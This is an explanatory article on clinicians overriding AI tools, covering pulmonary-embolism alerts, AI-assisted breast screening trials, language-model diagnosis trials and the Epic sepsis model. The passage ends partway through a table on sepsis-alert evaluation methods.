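Overrides are harder to judge in everyday practice, because hospitals have no panel to check each scan. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows a large hospital system that introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung arteries. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert.

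The radiologist and the AI agreed on 96.7% of the 53,880 scans with an AI prediction, mostly that there was no clot. Radiologists dismissed the AI's alert on 1.7% of scans and diagnosed a clot that it had not flagged on 1.6%. They rejected about 30% of its alerts in the first year but only about 12% by the second. The data don't show whether they had learned that the alerts were usually right or had stopped checking them as carefully. Rejection rates continued to differ widely among radiologists, and some still rejected about half of the alerts after five years.

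In the study, some patients had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist diagnosed a clot and the AI did not. The radiologist and the AI agreed 54% of the time that the later scan showed no clot. This doesn't show that more than half of these overrides were wrong.

One reason is that patients diagnosed with a clot usually receive blood thinners, and a treated clot can dissolve before the next scan. A better comparison is with cases in which the radiologist and the AI both found a clot on the first scan. In those cases, both found one again on only 36% of the repeat scans. After an override, the radiologist found a clot again on 46% of the repeat scans, whether or not the AI agreed. The two percentages are not fully comparable, because the 36% leaves out repeat scans on which only the radiologist found a clot. Still, they give no clear sign that the overrides were less reliable than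 the shared diagnoses.

The reported percentages imply that only 48 patients had another scan, and that the 54% represents 26 of them. With so few patients, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 68%. More than 90% of the patients with a clot that only the radiologist had diagnosed had no second scan within the 30 days. Doctors may order a repeat scan because symptoms have returned or because they doubt the first diagnosis, so the patients who had one can't be treated as representative of the rest.

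Agreement on the second scan also does not establish what was there on the first. The radiologist and the AI can both miss a clot, and a radiologist who repeats a diagnosis may be repeating a mistake. A panel could determine what the original scans showed by rereading them without knowing what the radiologist or the AI had concluded.

The same problems affect the alerts that radiologists dismissed. The percentages imply that 26 of these patients had another scan, and that both the radiologist and the AI found a clot on eight of those scans. The radiologists may have missed those clots the first time, or the clots may have formed later.

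Patient outcomes also don't yet show whether the overrides helped. Radiologists diagnosed clots on 10.1% of scans before they had the AI and 10.3% afterwards. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe death rates as roughly unchanged, although deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients. The share of scans from emergency departments also rose, from 56% to 75%, so the patients may have been sicker. To estimate the software's effect on diagnosis and survival, the researchers plan to compare hospitals that adopted it at different times, and patients whose radiologist was assigned almost at random.

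## Breast cancer screening with AI

Breast screening programmes have an advantage over the hospital system with the lung-clot software because they invite the same women back every few years and so eventually learn about many of the cancers their readers missed. In large studies in Sweden and Germany, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than those working without it. In other studies, doctors who overruled the AI spared many women needless tests but also cleared some who later turned out to have cancer.

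### How a programme reads its scans

Screening programmes offer women without symptoms regular mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. In the UK, women aged 50 to 70 are invited every three years. In many European programmes, two specialists read every scan, which is called double reading. For 23% of the cancers that screening detected in Norway, one of the two readers had judged the scan normal, according to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*.

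When the readers disagree, two or more specialists review the scan in a consensus meeting, which British programmes call arbitration. Some centres also review scans this way when both readers were suspicious. The specialists either clear the woman or recall her for further tests, such as an ultrasound and perhaps a biopsy. Most recalled women do not have cancer.

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening round. These cancers generally have a worse outlook than those found at screening, so programmes track how often they occur. Doctors find other missed cancers at the next round. Because doctors take biopsies only from women they have recalled, researchers need years of follow-up to find out whether a dismissed scan showed a cancer.

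Programmes have added AI to this process in three main ways. Software can sort scans by risk, so that most get one human reader and the riskiest get two. It can replace one of the two readers, with people still settling disagreements. Or it can warn a reader who has just called a scan normal that the software rates as highly suspicious. In all three, people decide whom to recall, so the headline results are for experts assisted by AI.

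### The MASAI trial in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading in 2021 and 2022. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the AI-supported procedure. The software scored each scan from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each level. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The readers knew the score, and on scans scoring 8 or more they could also see marks around suspicious areas. They were told to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores, except for obvious false alarms.

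Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and did 44% less reading. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper that summarizes these results, also reports that false alarms did not rise significantly.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that the rate of interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This 12% reduction could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so.

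Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, while sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers, which for the AI group is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55). Sensitivity was higher with AI mostly because screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The remaining extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening round or, in some cases, never have caused harm.

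MASAI provides strong evidence that AI helped these radiologists. It does not show whether the radiologists improved on the AI, because a radiologist read every scan in the AI group and the software never scored the control group's scans.

### The PRAIM study in Germany

The German PRAIM study was larger but not randomized. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists read scans from 461,818 women at 12 sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The software tagged more than half of the scans as normal. Its "safety net" showed a warning if a radiologist called a highly suspicious scan normal. A scan counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used the software.

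The radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI. Some used it for scans it tagged normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, which left the AI group with too many easy cases. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group. After the correction, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. Like MASAI, the study compares people using AI with people working without it, but it is weaker evidence because its results depend on the correction.

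PRAIM also recorded what radiologists did when they disagreed with the software. They saw 2,233 safety-net warnings and rejected 1,156 (52%). The 1,077 they accepted led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist may have spotted some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the women whose warnings the radiologists rejected had cancer, but the researchers plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

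The overrides in the other direction are easier to judge. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 scans as normal, but radiologists recalled 1,905 of those women. Twenty had cancer, so there were about 94 needless recalls for each cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

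### Scans that only the AI flagged

ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a Stockholm hospital, comes closer to a test of overrides because the AI and two radiologists read every scan independently. If any of them flagged it, two radiologists discussed it at a consensus meeting, where they could see the AI's score and markings. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, sorted the flagged scans by who had flagged them:

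| Flagged by | Scans | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

Radiologists at the consensus meeting dismissed 1,800 of the 1,886 scans that only the AI had flagged. They were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by a single radiologist, yet those recalls turned up fewer than half as many cancers. This suggests they trusted their colleagues too much and the AI too little. But a stricter standard also raises the share of recalled women who have cancer, because only the most suspicious scans pass it. The dismissed scans may have contained few cancers, and only follow-up can show how many.

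The doctors at the meeting also had good reason to doubt the AI's flags, because they knew two colleagues had looked at the scan and seen nothing. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) suspect that this made the doctors more likely to dismiss the flags, as they write in the main report on the trial, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. They planned a later study of interval cancers among the dismissed scans.

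The main report also compares different first readers, counting only the recalls and cancers that followed from their flags:

| First readers | Flagged | Recalled after consensus | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

With the AI as the only first reader, the programme would have found almost as many cancers as with two radiologists, with about half as many recalls. This result depends on the consensus meeting, where people dismissed 2,301 of the AI's 3,162 flags. If the hospital had recalled everyone the AI flagged, it would have made nearly twice as many recalls as under standard reading. The radiologists' dismissals were therefore valuable at the cut-off the hospital used, but their additional flags were less so. Adding two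 radiologists to the AI found 23 more cancers and caused 832 more needless recalls, or about 36 for each additional cancer.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller study in Aberdeen, in which readers saw the AI's opinion only after routine double reading had cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled. The AI flagged 1,345 of 10,889 women in this way. The readers dismissed 1,290 of these flags and recalled the other 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the second look added about 10%. Arbitration had already cleared four of the 11 women.

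Most of these reviews took less than 30 seconds. The readers made 54% of the dismissals because the area looked much the same on an earlier mammogram, and 30% because it looked benign. The study does not yet have the three years of follow-up needed to check whether the readers were right.

### Cancers dismissed at arbitration in London

The best evidence on AI flags that readers dismissed comes from old scans whose outcomes researchers already knew. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres, with 39 months of follow-up. They kept the original first reader's opinion and replaced the second reader with an AI from Google, which employs some of the authors. Then 22 experienced readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the scans under each centre's usual rules, both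 for this combination and for the original pairs of human readers. As in other reader studies, no patient's care depended on their decisions.

After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two human readers, and specificity was 96.8% with the AI and 96.5% with two human readers. Sensitivity is much lower than in MASAI because the researchers also counted cancers found at the next screening round, three years later. The AI cut total reading time by an estimated 40%, even though it led to 53% more arbitrations.

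Before arbitration, either the AI or the first reader had flagged 32% of the interval cancers and 34% of the next-round cancers, about twice the share that two human readers had flagged. The arbitrators dismissed most of these flags, which could have led to earlier diagnoses. This reduced the figures to 9% and 8%, only slightly above the results for two human readers.

The paper's counts and percentages show how they treated the AI's flags:

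| Women flagged by the AI | Number | Cleared at arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screening | about 332 | 13 (4%) |
| Cancer found later | about 105 | 80 (76%) |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 (74%) |

The arbitrators kept nearly all the cancers that the original readers had found and removed three quarters of the false alarms. But when the AI flagged women whose cancer was diagnosed later, the arbitrators cleared them just as often as they cleared flagged women without cancer. They were no better at telling these harder cases from false alarms when both first readers were human, removing about 60% of each.

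This is partly because of how the groups are defined. The cancers found later are the ones the original readers did not flag, so readers with the same training would probably find them hard to see too. Some of the AI's correct flags were right by luck. Experts had marked the true location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women with cancer whom the arbitrators cleared, and for 36 of those 84 the AI had pointed to the wrong place. Recalling those 36 women might not have led to a diagnosis.

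Earlier mammograms, which Google's AI does not look at, may have misled the arbitrators in some cases. Three quarters of the 93 women had an earlier mammogram, compared with about half of all the women whose scans went to arbitration with the AI. An area that has not changed in three years is usually harmless, so the arbitrators had reason to be reassured, but in some of the 93 women it was cancer.

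### How the two errors trade off

Of every 1,000 women in the London figures, about 16 have a cancer that doctors will diagnose within 39 months. The AI flags about 10 of them and about 68 of the other 984. Arbitrators then clear about 52 of the 78 flagged women, including about 2 with cancer. This example leaves out the flags that the human first reader adds.

| Per 1,000 women | AI alone | After arbitration |
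|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 10 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Needless recalls | 68 | 18 |
| Sensitivity | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| Specificity | 93.1% | 98.2% |
| Accuracy | 92.6% | 97.4% |

The dismissals raise accuracy by almost five percentage points, because the AI was wrong on 50 of the 52 dismissed flags. The other two flags were cancers, an eighth of the total, so the dismissals also lower sensitivity by 12.5 percentage points. They avoid 25 needless recalls for each cancer missed. They therefore do more good than harm if a programme considers a missed cancer as bad as 10 needless recalls, but more harm than good if it considers one as bad as 50, despite the higher accuracy.

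Readers in these studies do not seem to weigh missed cancers against needless recalls consistently. In Germany, they overrode the AI's "normal" tags, which led to 94 needless recalls per cancer found. In Stockholm, they added their own flags to the AI's, which led to 36. In London, arbitrators gave up one cancer for every 25 needless recalls they avoided. Someone who thought a missed cancer was as bad as 30 needless recalls would object to all three. The comparison is rough, because the programmes differ and not every cancer dismissed in London could have been found at the time. If only half could, the London figure would be about 50, which is consistent with Stockholm's but still well below Germany's.

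### Changing the cut-off instead

A programme can also reduce false alarms by raising the AI's cut-off, so the alternatives to arbitration include using the AI at different cut-offs. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, found that recalls fell by about a fifth in some programmes that introduced AI and rose by 13% in another. It attributes the difference to the cut-off and how programmes settle disagreements, rather than to the software.

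Whether a higher cut-off would do better than arbitrators depends on whether the AI's scores separate future cancers from false alarms. Norwegian data on another AI system suggest they do to some extent. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, the 3% of scans with the highest scores included 19% of the interval cancers, and the top 10% included 38%. That is about 11 interval cancers per 1,000 scans in the top 3% and 5 per 1,000 in the next 7%.

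The London arbitrators could not use such differences, because Google's software showed them boxes around suspicious areas but no scores. A flag that barely passed the cut-off looked the same as one the AI rated almost certain to be cancer. Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value for each box and letting the AI take earlier mammograms into account, as the German software already does. They also raise the possibility of recalling women without arbitration when the AI is very confident.

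## Doctors and language models diagnosing written cases

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can generate possible diagnoses, reasons for them and suggestions for further tests from a description of a patient. Researchers mostly test them on written cases, in which doctors read an account of a patient's symptoms, examination and laboratory results and write down the most likely diagnoses. Graders then score the answers without knowing who wrote them. Some of the doctors are allowed to use a language model, and the more informative studies also test the model alone. In the trials below that did so, the model scored at least as well on average as the doctors it assisted, and sometimes much better. Trials with live patients have so far found little benefit from the models' advice.

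### The 2024 trial of GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases. All the doctors could use their usual reference works and search engines, and a randomly chosen half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. The cases described real patients and were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have memorized the answers.

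For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses and listed the findings for and against each. They then chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Graders gave one point for each plausible diagnosis, up to two for the findings in favour of it and up to two for the findings against it. They also gave up to two points for the final diagnosis and up to two for the next steps, for a maximum of 19.

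The median score was 74% for doctors without GPT-4 and 76% for doctors with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The scores graded written reasoning as well as the final diagnosis, so a doctor who got only the final diagnosis wrong would still score 17 out of 19, or 89%. Some of GPT-4's lead may reflect fuller written reasoning. On the final diagnosis alone, doctors with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of a better answer, but the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 2.8.

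GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, using a prompt the researchers had refined. The doctors who had GPT-4 didn't see those answers. They wrote their own prompts without training, and nine of the 25 had used such a model once or never. A doctor who asked only which diseases cause a certain rash would not have seen GPT-4's full answer, so could not have overridden it. Others may have seen the right diagnosis and dismissed it, much as radiologists gave too little weight to AI predictions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial didn't measure how much each problem contributed. The 16-point gap between GPT-4 and the assisted doctors is therefore a poor estimate of how much overrides reduced accuracy.

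A similar trial on treatment decisions had a different result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered questions about how to manage five patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. GPT-4 alone scored only slightly higher than the doctors who used it, with a median of 42% against 41%. The median for doctors without it was 34%. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) later tested o1-preview, a newer OpenAI model, on the same cases, and it scored 89%.

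### Showing every doctor the model's answer

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors do better when someone else writes the prompt, as they should if poor prompting was the problem in 2024. The study had 70 doctors and used the same six cases and scoring. The researchers wrote standing instructions for a version of GPT-4, so a doctor only had to paste in the case. The model then listed five diagnoses and seven next steps. It could also compare its answer with the doctor's and criticize both.

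The doctors scored 75% on average without the model. Those who answered first and then saw the model's opinion rose to 82%, and a separate group who saw its opinion first scored 85%. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of doctors who saw its opinion. That estimate comes from only 30 of the model's answers, and the graders counted its first three next steps even though nobody had told it to put the best ones first. Still, most of the gap that the earlier trial found between the model and doctors using it had disappeared. The new instructions probably explain much of the change, although these doctors were also more used to chatbots.

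Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. One possible reason is that the model's second opinions were not independent of the doctor's answer. The model was instructed to analyse the case before considering that answer. But in a sample of cases where it had the answer, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it answered first. Even so, seeing the second opinion raised doctors' scores on these decisions in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

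Training may also help. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Pakistani university LUMS, with 60 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without. Because both groups had taken the course, the trial didn't measure how much the training added.

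### Correct diagnoses that doctors rejected

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) recorded doctors' answers before and after they saw the model's, which makes overrides much easier to count. The 97 participants, three quarters of them kidney specialists, tried to diagnose difficult kidney cases. In the AI group, 53 doctors first answered alone, then saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answers. The suggestion for each case was fixed, so the doctors' skill at prompting did not affect what they saw.

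An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. Doctors without AI were right 37.2% of the time, doctors with AI were right 57.5% of the time after seeing its suggestion, and GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time. The comparison between the two groups of doctors may overstate the benefit of AI, because the doctors without it had no other reference sources to consult.

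In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these. The other 93 were harmful overrides, because the doctor saw the correct diagnosis but submitted a list without it. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after the doctor saw an incorrect suggestion. Even if GPT-5 had been wrong on all of the other 68, the doctors would have gained less by keeping their own answers there than they lost on the 93.

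| Trial | Doctors alone | Assisted doctors | AI alone | Who wrote the prompt for assisted doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | Each doctor |
| *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* | 34% | 41% | 42% | Each doctor |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% | Researchers |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | Researchers |
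| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | Researchers |

(The first two trials report median scores, the next two rows average scores, and the last row the share of answers with the correct diagnosis in the top three.)

These trials suggest that a good prompt is not enough when doctors can discard the model's answer. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of similar studies, also found that doctors using a model did not consistently outperform the model alone.

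Doctors accept more of a language model's advice when it comes with a citation, including more of its wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered questions about cases, first alone and then with a language model, producing 736 pairs of answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with the model. When doctors were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. When doctors were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time without a citation and only 35% with one.

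Whether such citations help depends on how often the model is right when the two disagree. Take 100 disagreements in which either the doctor or the model is right, and apply those percentages:

| Model right in | Doctors right at the end, no citation | Doctors right at the end, with citation | Always following the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 63 | 56 | 50 |
| 57 of 100 | 59 | 59 | 57 |
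| 80 of 100 | 46 | 69 | 80 |

When the model is unreliable, doctors do best by being sceptical, and their overrides raise accuracy. When the model is right in 80 of the 100 disagreements, citations help a lot, but doctors would be more accurate if they always followed the model. The calculation assumes that the citations themselves changed the doctors' behaviour, but the study compared answers with and without supporting citations, and these may have differed in other ways.

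### Good suggestions left out of treatment plans

A treatment plan can include both the doctor's ideas and the model's, but a final diagnosis usually has to be one or the other. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; since expanded) describes a 2026 trial with 101 American generalist doctors. The cases came from messages in which Stanford doctors asked specialists for advice, with details changed to protect patients. Each doctor wrote plans for six patients: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked.

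The researchers scored the plans against lists of actions that specialists had rated as appropriate or harmful. Precision, *P*, is the share of a plan's actions that are appropriate. Recall, *R*, is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan includes. Both give more weight to actions with more serious consequences. The score combines them:

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A plan that includes only appropriate actions but leaves out half of the necessary ones has *P* = 1 and *R* = 0.5, so it scores 0.67. If the doctor then adds suggestions that raise *R* to 0.8 but lower *P* to 0.9, the score rises to 0.85.

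Doctors with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than doctors without AI, but still scored below the leading models working alone. Prompting explains less of this gap than in 2024, because the models working alone got nearly the same instructions as the doctors. Some doctors with access never used the AI, and those who did sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case. The transcripts also show that doctors often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested.

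The doctors also thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had not mentioned in its answers to their questions. Wu and colleagues calculate that adding all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to the doctors' own plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' plans or the advice GPT-5.4 gave them. A fuller prompt might have elicited some of the missing actions, so this is weaker evidence about what the model could do at its best.

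The scoring also favours long plans. Omissions made up more than 80% of the models' severe errors, and the grading software often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. A doctor may have left out follow-up advice because it seemed too obvious to write down, so some omissions may have lowered the score more than they would have harmed patients.

### What a written case leaves out

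The main objection to all these trials is that someone has done much of the diagnostic work before the participants start reading. A doctor with a real patient has to decide what to ask, what to examine and which answers matter. Goh and colleagues made their cases harder by replacing telltale medical terms with plain descriptions, so that "livedo reticularis" became a purple, red, lacy rash. But readers still learned that the patient had a lacy rash and that it was worth mentioning. The researchers warned that their results did not justify letting the model diagnose patients without a doctor, partly because the cases did not test interviewing or data collection.

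Some evidence suggests that this selection helps the models. Wu and colleagues had specialists choose details that should not change the right advice, such as an unrelated past illness, and added them to each case. Every model performed worse with the added details. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies in which language models outperformed people in only a third of direct comparisons, and did so less often when the task was more realistic or the clinicians were more experienced.

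### Records from an emergency department

Brodeur and colleagues answered part of the objection by using unedited hospital records. They gave the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department to OpenAI's o1 and to two experienced internists. Each listed up to five diagnoses for each of three points in the patient's stay, using only what was in the record by then. Two other doctors read each patient's full record, including later visits, to settle the true diagnosis. They then graded the lists and could rarely tell which came from a person.

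| Share of lists with the exact or a very close diagnosis | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival, after a nurse's assessment | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, concluded that o1 "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department" (Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026)). The study shows that o1's advantage does not depend on tidy summaries. Its lead was largest when patients first arrived and their records contained the least information.

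However, the records contain other people's diagnostic work. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), the information on arrival included the nurse's notes and presumptive diagnosis. By the next stage it included the emergency doctor's findings and reasoning, and on admission the ward team's assessment. The two doctors in the comparison couldn't see or question the patient either, so they lacked information that a doctor at the bedside would have, such as how distressed the patient looked.

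In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the machine learning researcher Gustavo Carneiro pointed out that the task was to give second opinions, not to make decisions about patients in real time. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected that the study does not show where the model fails, for example whether its errors are concentrated among elderly patients or people who don't speak English. That information would help a doctor decide when to override it. The study didn't test doctors assisted by o1, so it can't show whether the two internists would have improved on o1's lists.

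### Advice about live patients

In April 2026 Google DeepMind launched AI co-clinician, a research programme in which an AI system is meant to work directly with patients under a doctor's supervision, according to *the proof problem* (2026) in the newsletter Dose of AI. Written cases do not test whether an AI system can question patients itself. Two trials in Africa instead tested language models that advised health workers as they treated patients.

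In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. The health workers saw each patient, drafted a care plan, received a language model's comments and could then revise the plan. A doctor at the clinic separately examined and treated the same patient, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. This let the researchers compare the plans with evidence that did not come from the health worker's notes.

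The workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. On average, though, the revised plans did not agree significantly better with the doctors' diagnoses or detect more of the conditions found in the tests. The workers were only slightly more likely to follow a recommendation when it matched the doctor's decision, whereas the kidney doctors had almost never given up a right answer for a wrong one.

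When academic doctors later reviewed a selection of the notes, they did see signs of better care, particularly in managing long-term risks. ReachMD's *Generative AI Decision Support in Kenyan Primary Care Trial* (2026) reports that clinicians with the AI tool in a trial at 16 clinics produced better diagnostic notes and treatment plans, but the share of patients whose treatment failed within 14 days did not change significantly. In both trials, the model improved what clinicians wrote more clearly than it improved patients' results, which is a reason for caution about studies that grade only written answers.

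Both trials compared care with and without the model's advice, so neither shows whether the clinicians should have followed it more or less closely. A model that receives only a health worker's notes can't correct for a symptom the worker never asked about. To judge the clinicians' overrides, researchers would also need to score the model's recommendations against the clinic doctors' findings and the laboratory results.

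## Sepsis alerts that doctors outperformed

Sepsis alert software continuously scans the records of every patient in a hospital, without anyone requesting it, and notifies a nurse or doctor when a risk score passes a cut-off. Researchers at a hospital that used the Epic Sepsis Model, the best-known example in the United States, tested it and found that it performed poorly. Part of its apparent accuracy came from using orders placed by doctors who already suspected sepsis.

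### How a sepsis alert works

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that it contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which mortality was 4% higher for each hour treatment was delayed.

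No single test confirms sepsis, so researchers use definitions that combine several signs. A common one, Sepsis-3, requires organ damage and a suspected infection. In practice, researchers count an infection as suspected only if doctors ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave antibiotics. The reference standard therefore depends partly on what the doctors did.

Epic Systems makes the record-keeping software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems used at the time of the first major test, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company built its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient visits to three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and released it in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from the record:

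*total* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₃*x*₃ + …

Each *x* is a fact such as a pulse rate, a laboratory result or whether the patient has received antibiotics, and each *b* is a weight that the developers estimated from past patients. The software converts the total into a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic suggested a cut-off between 5 and 8 for sending alerts, and Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, chose 6.

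### The 2021 test in Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores for 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. They left out stays in which staff could have received its alerts, so the doctors were working without it. The model's AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At the cut-off of 6, the researchers' counts work out as follows:

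| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases even though it flagged 18% of all hospital stays. It was better than chance, since flagging 18% of stays at random would have caught only 18% of the cases. But only 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. They would have had to check 109 to find one who would develop it within the next four hours.

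Doctors had also treated most of the flagged cases in time without any alert. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, which is one such patient for every 38 alerts.

Epic disputed the study. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company called the approach hypothetical and objected that nobody had tuned the model to the hospital first. One of the researchers accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but said that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise. The NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, says Epic's definition was based on sepsis-related treatment and care. Either way, Epic's definition reflected what doctors had done, which is easier to predict for a model with access to their orders.

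### Scores that rise after the doctor acts

Suppose a patient arrives at a hospital that sends alerts at a score of 6:

| Time | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | The patient arrives | 2 |
| 10:00 | A nurse records a fever and a fast pulse | 4 |
| 10:15 | A doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood tests | 4 |
| 10:40 | The doctor orders antibiotics, and the alert goes off | 9 |
| 11:00 | Results show organ damage, so the patient now meets the definition of sepsis | 9 |
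| Next day | The patient is in intensive care | 20 |

To test whether the model could have given the doctor new information, a researcher has to count only the scores up to the time the doctor acted. Here the doctor acted at 10:15, when the score was still 4, so the model missed the case. A researcher who counts scores up to 11:00 will instead record a success with 20 minutes' warning, and one who counts all scores up to discharge will also find a high score and record a success.

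Kamran and colleagues applied all three methods to 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, or a lactate test as a sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. Lactate builds up when tissues lack oxygen.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
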